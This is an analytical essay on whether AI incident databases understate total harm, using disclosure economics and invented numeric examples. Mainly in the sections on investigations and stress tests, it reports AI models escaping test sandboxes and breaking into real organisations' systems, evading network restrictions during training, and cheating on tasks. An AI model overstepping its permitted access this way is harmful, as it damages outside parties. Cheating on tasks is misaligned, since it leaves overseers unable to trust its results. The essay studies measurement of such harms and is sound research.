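# Do AI incident reports understate total harm, and can the concealed part be estimated from them?

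## How an event becomes an AI incident report

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Several public databases collect such events, mostly from the news, and journalists, researchers and governments use them to gauge how much harm AI does. *The Guardian* relied on one of these databases when it reported that fraud with deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people) had reached "industrial scale" (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). The databases can include only what somebody has made public, and the company that built the system can often influence whether that happens.

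In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into the website of an Australian health department. The event is listed in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (*AIM*) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). If the developer of such an agent found a break-in like this in its own logs before the department noticed, it could tell the department, tell the public, or fix the fault and say nothing. Disclosing the break-in would bring a disclosure penalty, which is whatever the developer loses once people know, such as fines, lawsuits, lost customers and stricter rules. These losses are a real prospect, since Australia's prime minister responded to the June breach by announcing a regulator with the power to impose penalties. Staying silent has a concealment cost, which includes the risk that somebody finds out. If developers have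 often stayed silent, the public record is a poor guide to how many incidents happened. The questions are then how far the record falls short and whether the missing part can be estimated from the public part.

### Terms

A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not. The reported count is the number of incidents in a given period that the public knows about, regardless of who disclosed them. An undetected incident is one that nobody has noticed, including one whose victims feel the harm but don't suspect that an AI system caused it. The concealed remainder is the set of incidents that a developer knows about but keeps from the public. Total harm is the harm from all incidents, whether reported, concealed or undetected.

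A few incidents add to total harm but fit none of these categories. If a woman knows how a chatbot harmed her son and tells only her family, for example, the incident is neither public nor undetected, and no company is keeping it secret.

"Unreported" incidents include both those that developers conceal and those they have missed. An argument about what developers have reason to hide can at best account for the concealed ones, since developers can't hide incidents they don't know about.

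Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the database includes them, which is why it has an entry for self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights. The OECD puts events that could plausibly lead to an incident in a separate category, called hazards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act requires actual harm, whereas California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls but nobody has yet been harmed.

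### The databases

McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, modelling it on aviation's accident records. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes an incident and whether the incident is new. Most reports come from a small group of people. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that in May 2024 seven submitter names, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for about 70% of the incidents, and that the reports came mainly from American and British outlets, most often *The Guardian*. The AIID held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, and its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end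 of July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works in much the same way. Anyone may submit an entry, and reviewers check it before it appears. Its scope is wider because it includes controversies, such as the one over Adobe's use of competitors' images to train an image generator. AIAAIC defines an incident as, among other things, an event "that becomes public". Read literally, this definition excludes any event that stays secret.

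The OECD's monitor collects events with software instead of relying on submissions. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The process uses a rolling four-day window, Mengesha and colleagues note, so an event that stays in the news longer can become several entries. The monitor also includes much that few people would call an incident. The entries for 10 November 2026 include a British fraudster who forged takeover documents with ChatGPT, but also a forecast of job losses in Germany over fifteen years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts (both as hazards). The Australian break-in of June also has an entry under that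 date, because the day's news was about the new regulator. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor in the first half of 2026; by mid-November the combined total was about 18,935.

The fourth well-known source, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, classifies the incidents in the AIID and rates how severe the harm was, according to the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). It gathers no incidents of its own, so adding its total to the AIID's would count the same events twice.

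In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the first three databases as they stood in early September 2026 and removed duplicates. They used language models to check each OECD record for actual harm and for an AI system's part in it, then grouped records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since January 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC combined and another 6,129 from the OECD's monitor. The OECD figure is about a third below the number of incidents the monitor had listed months earlier, because of overlap with the other two databases, screening, and the merging of entries for the same event.

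Even the figure of 9,001 depends on what counts as one incident. Allmendinger and colleagues count each harmful event or continuing episode once, along with any lawsuits that follow. Paeth and colleagues describe how hard it is to separate one incident from another. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped to label families as tax cheats, and an editor could record this as one incident or as one for each family. The same question arises when a translation system makes the same offensive error for thousands of users. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. Until it is settled, two people counting the same events in good faith can reach very different totals.

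### What an event has to get through

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass through to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, and someone has to recognise that an AI system caused it. A record has to exist and survive, and it has to reach a person who makes it public. A database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit that database's definition of an AI incident.

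Detection often fails, even inside companies that monitor their systems closely. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Signs of trouble are also spread across the developer, the cloud provider and the firms that build products on the model, so no single company sees them all.

Attributing an event to AI, and then to a particular developer, is a separate difficulty. A person who is refused a loan may not know that a model scored the application. Even when everyone agrees that AI played a part, the developer may be unknown. A deepfake used in a scam, for example, seldom identifies the system that made it. According to MIT's *Alleged Developers*, the developer is unknown for almost half of reported incidents.

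The next filter is disclosure, where the developer's choice matters most. Victims, litigants and reporters can also make an incident public. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported only 33 of 1,901 incidents in their own filings with the US securities regulator. McGregor blames liability for companies' reluctance to disclose. A plaintiff's lawyer could use the courts to obtain a candid written account of a harm and its causes, so many companies log user complaints, bug reports and model flaws, and avoid the word "incident".

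If an engineer closes a ticket as a bug and nobody checks whether it harmed anyone, the company knows about the failure but not about any harm it caused. This blurs the line between concealed and undetected harm. A developer can therefore reduce the amount of harm it conceals by not investigating, without reducing the number of people hurt.

Because of the last two filters, a database's total is not quite the same as the reported count. Atherton, who edits the AIID, found AI-generated political videos from Kosovo's election in 2026 and searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, at least fifteen of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo. The local press had already reported the older cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

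Some harms easily become incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral, after which the company issues a statement. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No applicant can afford to pursue a case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces the system before anyone has identified the pattern.

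The share of events that become reports is the product of the shares that pass each filter. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000 occurrences of each of these two harms. It combines the six filters into three, and each share applies only to events that passed the previous filter.

| Filter | Chatbot reply: share that passes | Left of 1,000 | Credit model: share that passes | Left of 1,000 |
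|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 900 | 20% | 200 |
| Attribution to AI | 95% | 855 | 10% | 20 |
| Disclosure | 80% | 684 | 5% | 1 |

An incident's reporting probability is the chance that it enters the public record after it happens. This probability is 0.684 for the chatbot reply and 0.001 for the credit model. Although the two harms were equally common, a reader of the record would see 685 incidents, all but one of them about chatbots, and might well conclude that credit models are harmless. The credit model's reporting probability is so low because its incidents must pass three filters in a row, though none of the filters looks absurdly strict on its own.

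Now let the companies behind the chatbots grow more secretive, so that disclosure falls from 80% to 40%. The record drops from 685 incidents to 343, and the harm has not changed at all. Mengesha and colleagues make the general point that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use AI systems, how often a given amount of use does harm, and how likely an incident is to come to light. In symbols,

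reported count = use × incidents per unit of use × reporting probability.

A rise or fall on the left side of the equation can come from any of the three terms on the right. Aviation has the same problem, despite its success with shared records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that, according to NASA, the voluntary reports the agency collects from aviation cannot show total frequency or a stable trend.

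### Three ways to understate harm

The most obvious shortfall is in the number of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure this gap for conversations in which US users talk to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. The AIID had twelve matching entries for 2025, but their estimate for the year was about four million conversations. They started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, extended that share to all chatbots, and applied the rates of undesired replies that OpenAI had published for its models.

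The estimate of four million conversations may be too high, because OpenAI's rates of undesired replies come from "challenging" conversations, and the models may do better in ordinary ones. The estimate and the twelve AIID entries also count different things, since a bad reply does not always lead to injury, and an entry may cover a safety test or a general warning instead of one person's case. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still be 40,000 conversations compared with twelve entries. Concealment need not explain most of that gap, because the conversations are private and many of the people in them will never have thought of reporting anything.

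The record can also include an incident but omit most of its severity. Atherton's list for a single quarter includes three AIID entries: a woman in Guelph, Ontario, who reportedly lost $14,000 to a deepfake of the YouTube star MrBeast; the wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users by Discord's automated moderation; and the failure of Google's earthquake alerts to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey in 2023. A plain count gives all three equal weight. In the self-harm case, Mengesha and colleagues' software attributed between 10,000 and 110,000 instances of harm to 2025, nearly all of them from two of the year's twelve entries. Weighting the incidents would help, and MIT's tracker supplies weights, but these can be no better than the news reports they are based on, which often omit how many people the system reached. Developers have discretion here too, because they can conceal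 much of the harm by announcing a fault without disclosing how many people it affected.

Other harms don't occur as distinct incidents. Paeth and colleagues discuss a finding that YouTube's recommendations directed videos about election fraud towards viewers who already doubted the result. The effect on public life may be serious, but it is hard to identify a particular viewer who was harmed or the day it happened. The AIID has an entry for this case because someone studied it and published the result. Without such a study, there is no event to report, and the harm is missing from the record even if the developer is fully candid. For harms this diffuse, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the platforms instead of incident reports.

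Concealed incidents therefore make up only part of the first shortfall, and a related kind of concealment adds to the second when developers withhold the scale of incidents they admit. Attempts to estimate the concealed part from what developers reveal use two ideas from economics and statistics. One is equilibrium, a state in which each party does the best it can given what the others do, and everyone's beliefs match how the others behave. For example, if regulators expect developers to hide half of their incidents, and hiding half is the developers' best response to that expectation, neither side has a reason to change.

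An unknown quantity is identified when only one value of it fits the observable data and the stated assumptions. A count of 100 reported incidents does not identify how many happened, because it could come from 200 incidents with a reporting probability of one half or from 10,000 with a reporting probability of one in a hundred.

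## The case that reports track harm, or even exaggerate it

An incident count that leaves the total open may still show whether harm is growing. On this view the databases provide a floor. Somebody documented every event in them, so at least that many happened, and even if the true number is far higher, the two should rise and fall together. The reasoning rests on a shorter version of the previous section's formula:

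reported count = reporting probability × total number of incidents.

Suppose reports rise from 100 in one year to 150 in the next. If 20% of incidents are reported in both years, incidents rose from 500 to 750. If only 1% are reported, they rose from 10,000 to 15,000. The increase is 50% in either case, because the reporting rate cancels when one year's count is divided by the other's. We can therefore measure the growth in incidents without knowing what share goes unreported, as long as that share stays the same.

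Reports can show whether incidents are rising even if the probability that an incident gets reported changes somewhat. If reports double, incidents can have fallen only if that probability more than doubled. That seems unlikely within a year when the same few editors go through the same newspapers by the same rules.

Smaller changes in the number of reports are less reliable evidence of a change in incidents. If incidents rise from 500 to 800 while the reporting probability falls from 20% to 10%, reports fall from 100 to 80. A reader of the record would see a 20% improvement even though incidents rose by 60%. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, as the last row of the table shows.

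| Reporting probability | Incidents, year 1 to year 2 | Reports, year 1 to year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 20% | 500 to 800 | 100 to 160 |
| Falls from 20% to 10% | 500 to 800 | 100 to 80 |
| Rises from 20% to 30% | 500 to 400 | 100 to 120 |

The trend in reports can mislead even if each kind of incident keeps a constant probability of being reported. In the previous section's invented example, harmful chatbot replies and credit-model harms each occur 1,000 times, with reporting probabilities of 0.684 and 0.001. If the chatbot harms fall to 900 while the credit-model harms double to 2,000, incidents rise by 45%, from 2,000 to 2,900, but reports drop from 685 to 618. The overall reporting probability falls because more of the harm is now of a kind that few people notice. Anyone who trusts the trend therefore has to assume that the mix of harms is stable, as well as the reporting of each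 kind.

### An index built for insurers

Insurers care about the trend because they have to price policies for AI agents without much loss history. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) asked whether frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models no more than about a year behind the best, goes wrong less often per unit of use than it used to. This measure is similar to road deaths per mile driven.

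Their incident index averages four series for 2023 to 2025, each expressed as a multiple of its 2023 value. The first is the AIID's count of incidents that involve generative or frontier AI. The second combines OpenAI's disclosures: notices it received under the EU's Digital Services Act, moderation measures it took on its own initiative, and reports it sent to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The third combines the number of accounts Anthropic banned with its reports to the same centre. The fourth counts lawsuits over generative or frontier AI, from a database at George Washington University. For the other half of the ratio, they built a usage index from numbers of users, messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and what businesses spend on access to models.

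By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.26 times, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated this ratio leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and it fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, leaving only company disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

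Those gaps may also affect the headline figure. Excluding the AIID raises the 2025 incident index from 3.77 to 5.94, but removing one of four series from a plain average can raise it by at most a third, to 5.03. Something else also affects the result, most likely the missing 2023 values. Trout and colleagues claim only the direction of change, since three annual points can't formally establish a trend.

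Trout and colleagues also list the biases in each series. Public attention to AI grows along with its use, and more attention brings more submissions to the AIID, so reported incidents can seem to keep pace with use even if actual incidents don't. But a failure that made headlines in 2023 may get no coverage once AI is routine, so a growing share of incidents goes unreported. They think these two effects partly cancel, but they "suspect underreporting heavily dominates", though they don't estimate by how much. They also point out that businesses have reputational reasons to keep quiet about internal failures, whose true frequency nobody knows.

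A company that spends more on detection finds more violations to disclose, and many entries in company disclosures record harm that the company prevented, for example by banning an account before the user did any damage. The number of lawsuits depends on how keen lawyers are to bring them, as well as on how many people suffer harm.

Underreporting could explain the whole decline per unit of use only if the reporting probability had fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level in two years, say from 20% to 4%. This calculation treats the index as a count of incidents, which is generous. That is a steep fall, which gives some support to the claim that frontier AI fails less often per use. The claim about the total is much more sensitive to underreporting. If the reporting probability had only halved, incidents would have risen 7.5-fold instead of 3.8-fold.

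One of their comparisons stays within a single company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only an eighth. Over two years, the AIID's incidents per dollar of business spending on models fell by more than nine tenths. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's detection improved and hid some real progress. But the numbers would also fit if there was little progress to hide, and the AIID's figure fell so far because journalists had stopped writing up ordinary failures and spending grew faster than messages.

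### When watchers look harder

Human rights scholars have debated how better detection affects a trend. Political scientists score how governments treat people, using yearly reports from Amnesty International and the US State Department. For decades these scores hardly improved. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, argued that they stayed flat because the monitors had become stricter. The monitors had better information, investigated more places, and condemned conduct that earlier reports had let pass. A government that behaved in 2010 exactly as it had in 1980 would therefore get a worse score. Fariss called this a changing standard of accountability.

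To correct for it, Fariss treated repression as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that influences several measures. Some were scores from the yearly reports, and others were records of mass killings, which researchers revise as evidence emerges. The model let the standard behind the scores change from year to year but held the standard for killings fixed. When killings became rarer and the scores didn't move, the model attributed the difference to stricter monitors and raised its estimate of respect for human rights.

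Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) objected in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* that the model's upward trend came entirely from the data on killings. They replaced the scores for lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, ran the model again and got the same trend. When they relaxed the assumptions so that all the measures could carry similar weight, the trend disappeared. The objection is serious because a state might well give up massacres and go on torturing prisoners.

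In *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (2019), Fariss answered that the critics had looked for the drift at the wrong stage. Fariss argued that monitors change their standard when they decide what to investigate and write down, before academics code the reports, so consistent coding can't undo the change. Fariss also added simulations and further versions of the model, which again showed improvement.

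Resolving the dispute requires a measure that keeps a fixed standard and covers the same thing as the measures whose standards drift. Such a measure is hard to find for AI. Deaths seem to be the best candidate because the definition of a death doesn't change, but someone still has to connect the death with a chatbot, and lawyers and reporters have only recently begun to look for that connection.

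AI developers can suddenly look harder for incidents, as Anthropic did in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own past tests. Nine days later, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs searched, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026).

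In August, Anthropic came across transcripts that its search had missed and found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. A chart of the four incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden increase in the summer only because that was when someone checked.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than three thousand times as many as before. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that reports can track harm, at least for one kind of serious event at one company. But it depends on the company's own model reading the company's own logs, and because of the severity threshold, we can't tell how many milder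 cases there were. Logs of this kind also record what the model did to a computer system, so a break-in is much easier to find than harm to a person who reads a chatbot's reply and says nothing more.

### Entries that record no harm

Some sceptics suspect that the databases make AI look worse than it is, partly because they define incidents broadly. Agarwal and Nene note that the AIID accepts allegations and near misses. They also looked at six entries from 2024 in the AIAAIC Repository and found that three might not count as incidents, depending on the definition. One concerned OpenAI's use of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. Another concerned scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions, and they thought this case fell outside the OECD's definition altogether. Six entries are too few to estimate an error rate, but they illustrate how a wide definition can add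 entries to a database.

Duplicates also inflate counts, though perhaps only slightly where people check for them. Trout and colleagues found four pairs of entries describing the same dispute among the 415 in the litigation database. In one pair, a defamation claim over statements by ChatGPT was listed as both a Georgia state case and a federal case. Company figures can be inflated far more. When OpenAI withdrew a feature called discoverable links in 2024, it automatically removed the existing links. Trout and colleagues had to exclude these removals by hand, which would otherwise have made up over 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year.

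For a database to overstate the number of incidents, however, spurious entries have to do more than exist. They have to outnumber the real incidents that are missing:

entries = (reporting probability × total number of incidents) + spurious entries.

If 500 incidents occur and each has a 20% chance of being reported, a database will have about 100 genuine entries and lack about 400. It overstates the total only if it also has more than about 400 spurious entries, or four for every genuine one. If instead one entry in three is spurious, the database exceeds the true total only when more than two thirds of all incidents are reported. Allmendinger and colleagues cut the OECD monitor's total by about a third, which suggests errors of roughly this size or smaller. For most kinds of harm, reporting seems unlikely to be complete enough for such errors to make a database overstate the total.

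Spurious entries can still distort the trend. If editors admit more near misses each year, the count will grow even if harm doesn't. Separating near misses from actual harm, as the OECD's monitor does, would solve much of this.

### Stress tests and wider use

Deliberate tests provoke failures that might never occur in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) challenged Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to its generally available models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

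Nine in 43 is 21%, while the six runs in which Anthropic's first search found break-ins amount to roughly one in 23,500. The first rate is almost five thousand times the second, and neither measures how often Claude breaks into systems during ordinary use, such as writing emails. Testers look for conditions under which a model fails, so the number of failures they find depends on how many tests they run and how skilled they are. A developer that tests its models thoroughly can therefore end up with a worse record than a careless competitor.

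The total also depends on the unit of counting. Anthropic refers to AISI's nine runs as one incident and to its own six runs as three, which makes four incidents. Counting each run separately would give fifteen.

These cases still belong in the record. The tests affected outsiders, so the events were incidents under any of the usual definitions. The objection is stronger for wholly simulated tests, which cannot harm anyone outside them. If a database lists misbehaviour from a simulation beside a real break-in, a reader who adds the two together will exaggerate the harm.

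Wider use can also raise incident counts, even when failures are rare. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. At those rates, a million episodes would include 500 attempts and 100 successes, and ten million would include ten times as many of each, even if the model stayed the same.

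Incident counts can rise even while the technology improves. The same summary reports that, with prompts that discouraged cheating, Mythos Preview cheated on 3.8% of tasks done through a computer's graphical interface, compared with 31.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. If the older model did 1,000 such tasks and the newer one 10,000, cases of cheating would rise from 316 to 380, although the rate had fallen by 88%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described that model as much less likely than other recent models to overstep its boundaries or take actions that are hard to reverse, based on thousands of simulated scenarios.

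Such progress is rarely uniform. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model did better than its predecessor in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Whether incidents per use rise or fall will depend on what people ask for.

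The measure of use can also mislead. Trout and colleagues warn that the volume of data models process has grown because newer models reason at length before they answer and because Google runs AI on every search. If that volume overstates the growth in use, the incident rate per use will seem to fall faster than it really does.

The argument from wider use concerns the risk per use rather than total harm. If ten times as many people use a chatbot that is half as dangerous, five times as many people get hurt. A reader would then be right to infer from a rising count that chatbots are doing more harm, but wrong to infer that they have become more dangerous. A falling rate per use also doesn't show that the harm is getting milder. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, and contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits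 of 2025.

Analysts can correct for many of these distortions by adjusting for the amount of news coverage, applying today's definition to old events, removing duplicates and dividing the count by the amount of use. But these corrections work only if the remaining variation in the probability of reporting is unrelated to the developer's interests. Both the view that reports track harm and the view that they exaggerate it assume this. Anthropic, however, chose both to search its transcripts and to publish what it found. If a developer becomes less willing to disclose incidents as they grow more numerous, rising harm lowers the probability of reporting, and adjusting for news coverage or use won't reveal this drop.

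## The case that silence gives a developer away

A developer's reluctance to disclose incidents would matter much less if its silence were informative. If everyone knows that a company has investigated a dangerous fault in its chatbot, and the company publishes nothing, customers and regulators can infer that the findings were bad, since the company would have released reassuring ones. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, this inference leads a firm to reveal everything it knows, even if no law requires it to.

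### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague or say nothing but may not lie, and anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so discloses the true number.

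We can also reach this result in rounds. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith considers students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9. Anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 now looks worse than they are, so they reveal their grades too. That lowers the silent group's average to 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 reveals their grades, and so on until only the worst student has no reason to do so. Economists call this process unravelling.

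Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version, for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but can't falsify them. The salesman can always report everything, so whatever he chooses to report must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as favourable as the truth. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives makes estimates that match the truth on average. Since those estimates are never below the truth, they must match it every time. Milgrom suggested that the same kind of model could describe a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator, which is close to an AI developer's position.

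If this reasoning held for AI developers, they would conceal almost none of the harm, because they couldn't gain by hiding incidents they had found. Only undetected incidents would be missing from the record. A law against lying would then make a duty to disclose unnecessary.

### Streetcar companies and trusting readers

*Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) lists the conditions for unravelling. Outsiders must know that the firm has the information, disclosure must cost nothing, outsiders must be able to believe what the firm discloses, and each side must correctly anticipate how the other will behave. The paper studies American streetcar companies in the 1890s, a market that came close to meeting these conditions.

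In March 1895 the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, a newspaper for investors, began publishing a quarterly supplement on almost all of these companies. No law required them to disclose their earnings, but investors could assume that every company knew its own. About three quarters of the companies disclosed their earnings in the first supplement, and almost all of them did so by the eighth, in November 1896. Among the companies that had not yet disclosed, the better ones tended to do so first, as the theory predicts.

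Bourveau and colleagues attribute the early silence to companies not thinking far enough ahead. A company that expects its rivals to disclose at random will assume that investors treat silence as average news, so it will disclose only if its own results are above average. A company that expects its rivals to reason this way will realize that investors should take silence as a sign of below-average results, so it will disclose some below-average results too. Over several quarters, the companies seem to have learned to think further ahead.

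Audiences can also misjudge silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment using a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't revealed. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. So these senders, unlike the streetcar companies, were right to expect that withholding bad news would work.

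An invented example shows how much a developer can hide from readers who trust it in this way. Each problem the developer finds has a mildness score from 0 for the worst to 1 for the most trivial, with every score equally likely. If readers assume that silence means an average problem, with a score of 0.5, the developer will keep quiet about every problem that scores less than 0.5. Half of its problems stay hidden, and their true average is 0.25. Readers could correct their mistake if they later saw what the developer had withheld, but they never see a well-hidden incident.

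Readers also have limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports just the most favourable ones. The buyer infers that the omitted facts are no better than the worst of those reported, but never learns how much worse they are. A regulator with more test results than it can read is in much the same position.

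### When disclosure is costly

An admission of harm can lead to lawsuits and fines on top of any loss of reputation. The best-known model of costly disclosure is Verrecchia's, from 1983. In Smith's simplified version, disclosure costs the firm a fixed amount *c*, so the firm speaks only if its news is better than what outsiders would assume from silence by at least *c*. It therefore withholds everything below a threshold *T*, which satisfies

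*T* − *c* = the average of all values below *T*.

On the mildness scale, the average of the values below *T* is *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. If disclosure costs 0.1, the developer hides the worst fifth of its problems. At a cost of 0.5 or more, it discloses nothing. Outsiders correctly infer that silence means bad news, but they can't tell the terrible problems from those just below the threshold.

Smith notes a common criticism of this model, that the cost of disclosure stays the same however good or bad the news is. This is a weakness for AI incidents, because a company that has injured a thousand people will face larger claims than one that has injured a single person. Suppose the cost is instead 0.2 times the severity, where severity is 1 minus mildness. The average cost across all problems is still 0.1, but disclosure now costs more for the most severe problems, which the public most needs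 to know about. As a result, the developer hides the worst 29% of problems instead of the worst 20%.

A developer can also be penalised for staying silent. Marinovic and Varas (2016), who study disclosure under the threat of litigation, mention the $1.2 billion that Toyota paid to settle a criminal probe into its handling of unintended acceleration in its cars. In the simple model with a fixed cost, only the difference between the cost of speaking and the expected cost of silence matters. If speaking costs 0.1 and silence has an expected cost of 0.06, the developer behaves as though speaking cost 0.04 and hides only the worst 8%. If silence costs at least as much as speaking, unravelling resumes. But the expected cost of silence is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so even a very large fine may have little effect on a developer that expects to avoid detection.

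### When outsiders can't tell who knows

Marinovic and Varas also discuss the drug company GSK, which had concealed two internal studies before outside researchers published a 2007 paper on its diabetes drug Avandia. After the paper appeared, prescriptions and GSK's share price dropped sharply. Investors had evidently not assumed the worst from the company's silence, or the price would already have been low. They had little reason to do so if they didn't know the studies existed.

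Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold news even when its release wouldn't change the firm's future earnings. The one that became a standard model starts from outsiders' doubt about whether the manager knows anything. A manager who is truly ignorant can't prove it, and one with bad news can pass for ignorant. Silence then no longer implies the worst, because some of it comes from firms with nothing to report. (Political scientists have since used the same insight to model governments that hide repression.)

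This illustration applies Dye's model to an AI developer whose products each have one problem. A problem's mildness, *x*, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The developer has investigated any given problem with probability *p*. Outsiders know *p* but not which problems the developer has investigated. The developer wants them to think each problem is as mild as possible, and it discloses *x* for a problem it has investigated only if *x* exceeds a threshold *t*.

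When the developer is silent, it may not have investigated, which has probability 1 − *p*. In that case the average mildness is 1/2. Or it may have investigated and found something below the threshold, which has probability *pt*, and then the average is *t*/2. Outsiders weight these two possibilities to estimate the mildness of a problem about which they have heard nothing:

estimate after silence = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

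A developer whose problem lies exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so this estimate has to equal *t*. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

If the developer investigates three quarters of its problems, *p* = 0.75 and *t* = (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1/3. Of 100 problems, it investigates 75, discloses 50 and withholds 25.

The developer has disclosed two thirds of the problems it knows about, but these account for only 44% of the total severity. The 50 disclosed problems have an average severity of 1/3, for a total of 16.7, while the 25 withheld ones average 5/6, for a total of 20.8.

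The model also lets an outsider calculate the withheld share. Let *D* be the share of all problems that the developer discloses. This is *p*(1 − *t*), which simplifies to 1 − √(1 − *p*). The share it never investigated, 1 − *p*, must then be (1 − *D*)². Whatever is neither disclosed nor uninvestigated has been withheld:

withheld share = 1 − *D* − (1 − *D*)² = *D*(1 − *D*).

With *D* = 0.5, this gives the 25% found above. An outsider who can observe the disclosed share can therefore calculate the withheld share without knowing *p*, so the withheld share is identified, as defined earlier.

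| Investigated | Disclosed | Withheld | Share of known severity disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 10% | 9% | 28% |
| 75% | 50% | 25% | 44% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% | 83% |

A developer that starts to investigate more may at first conceal more, because it has more to conceal. The share it withholds falls again only once outsiders are fairly sure that it has investigated and so find its silence suspicious. The table also shows that a developer that conceals little may be disclosing almost everything it knows, or may know almost nothing.

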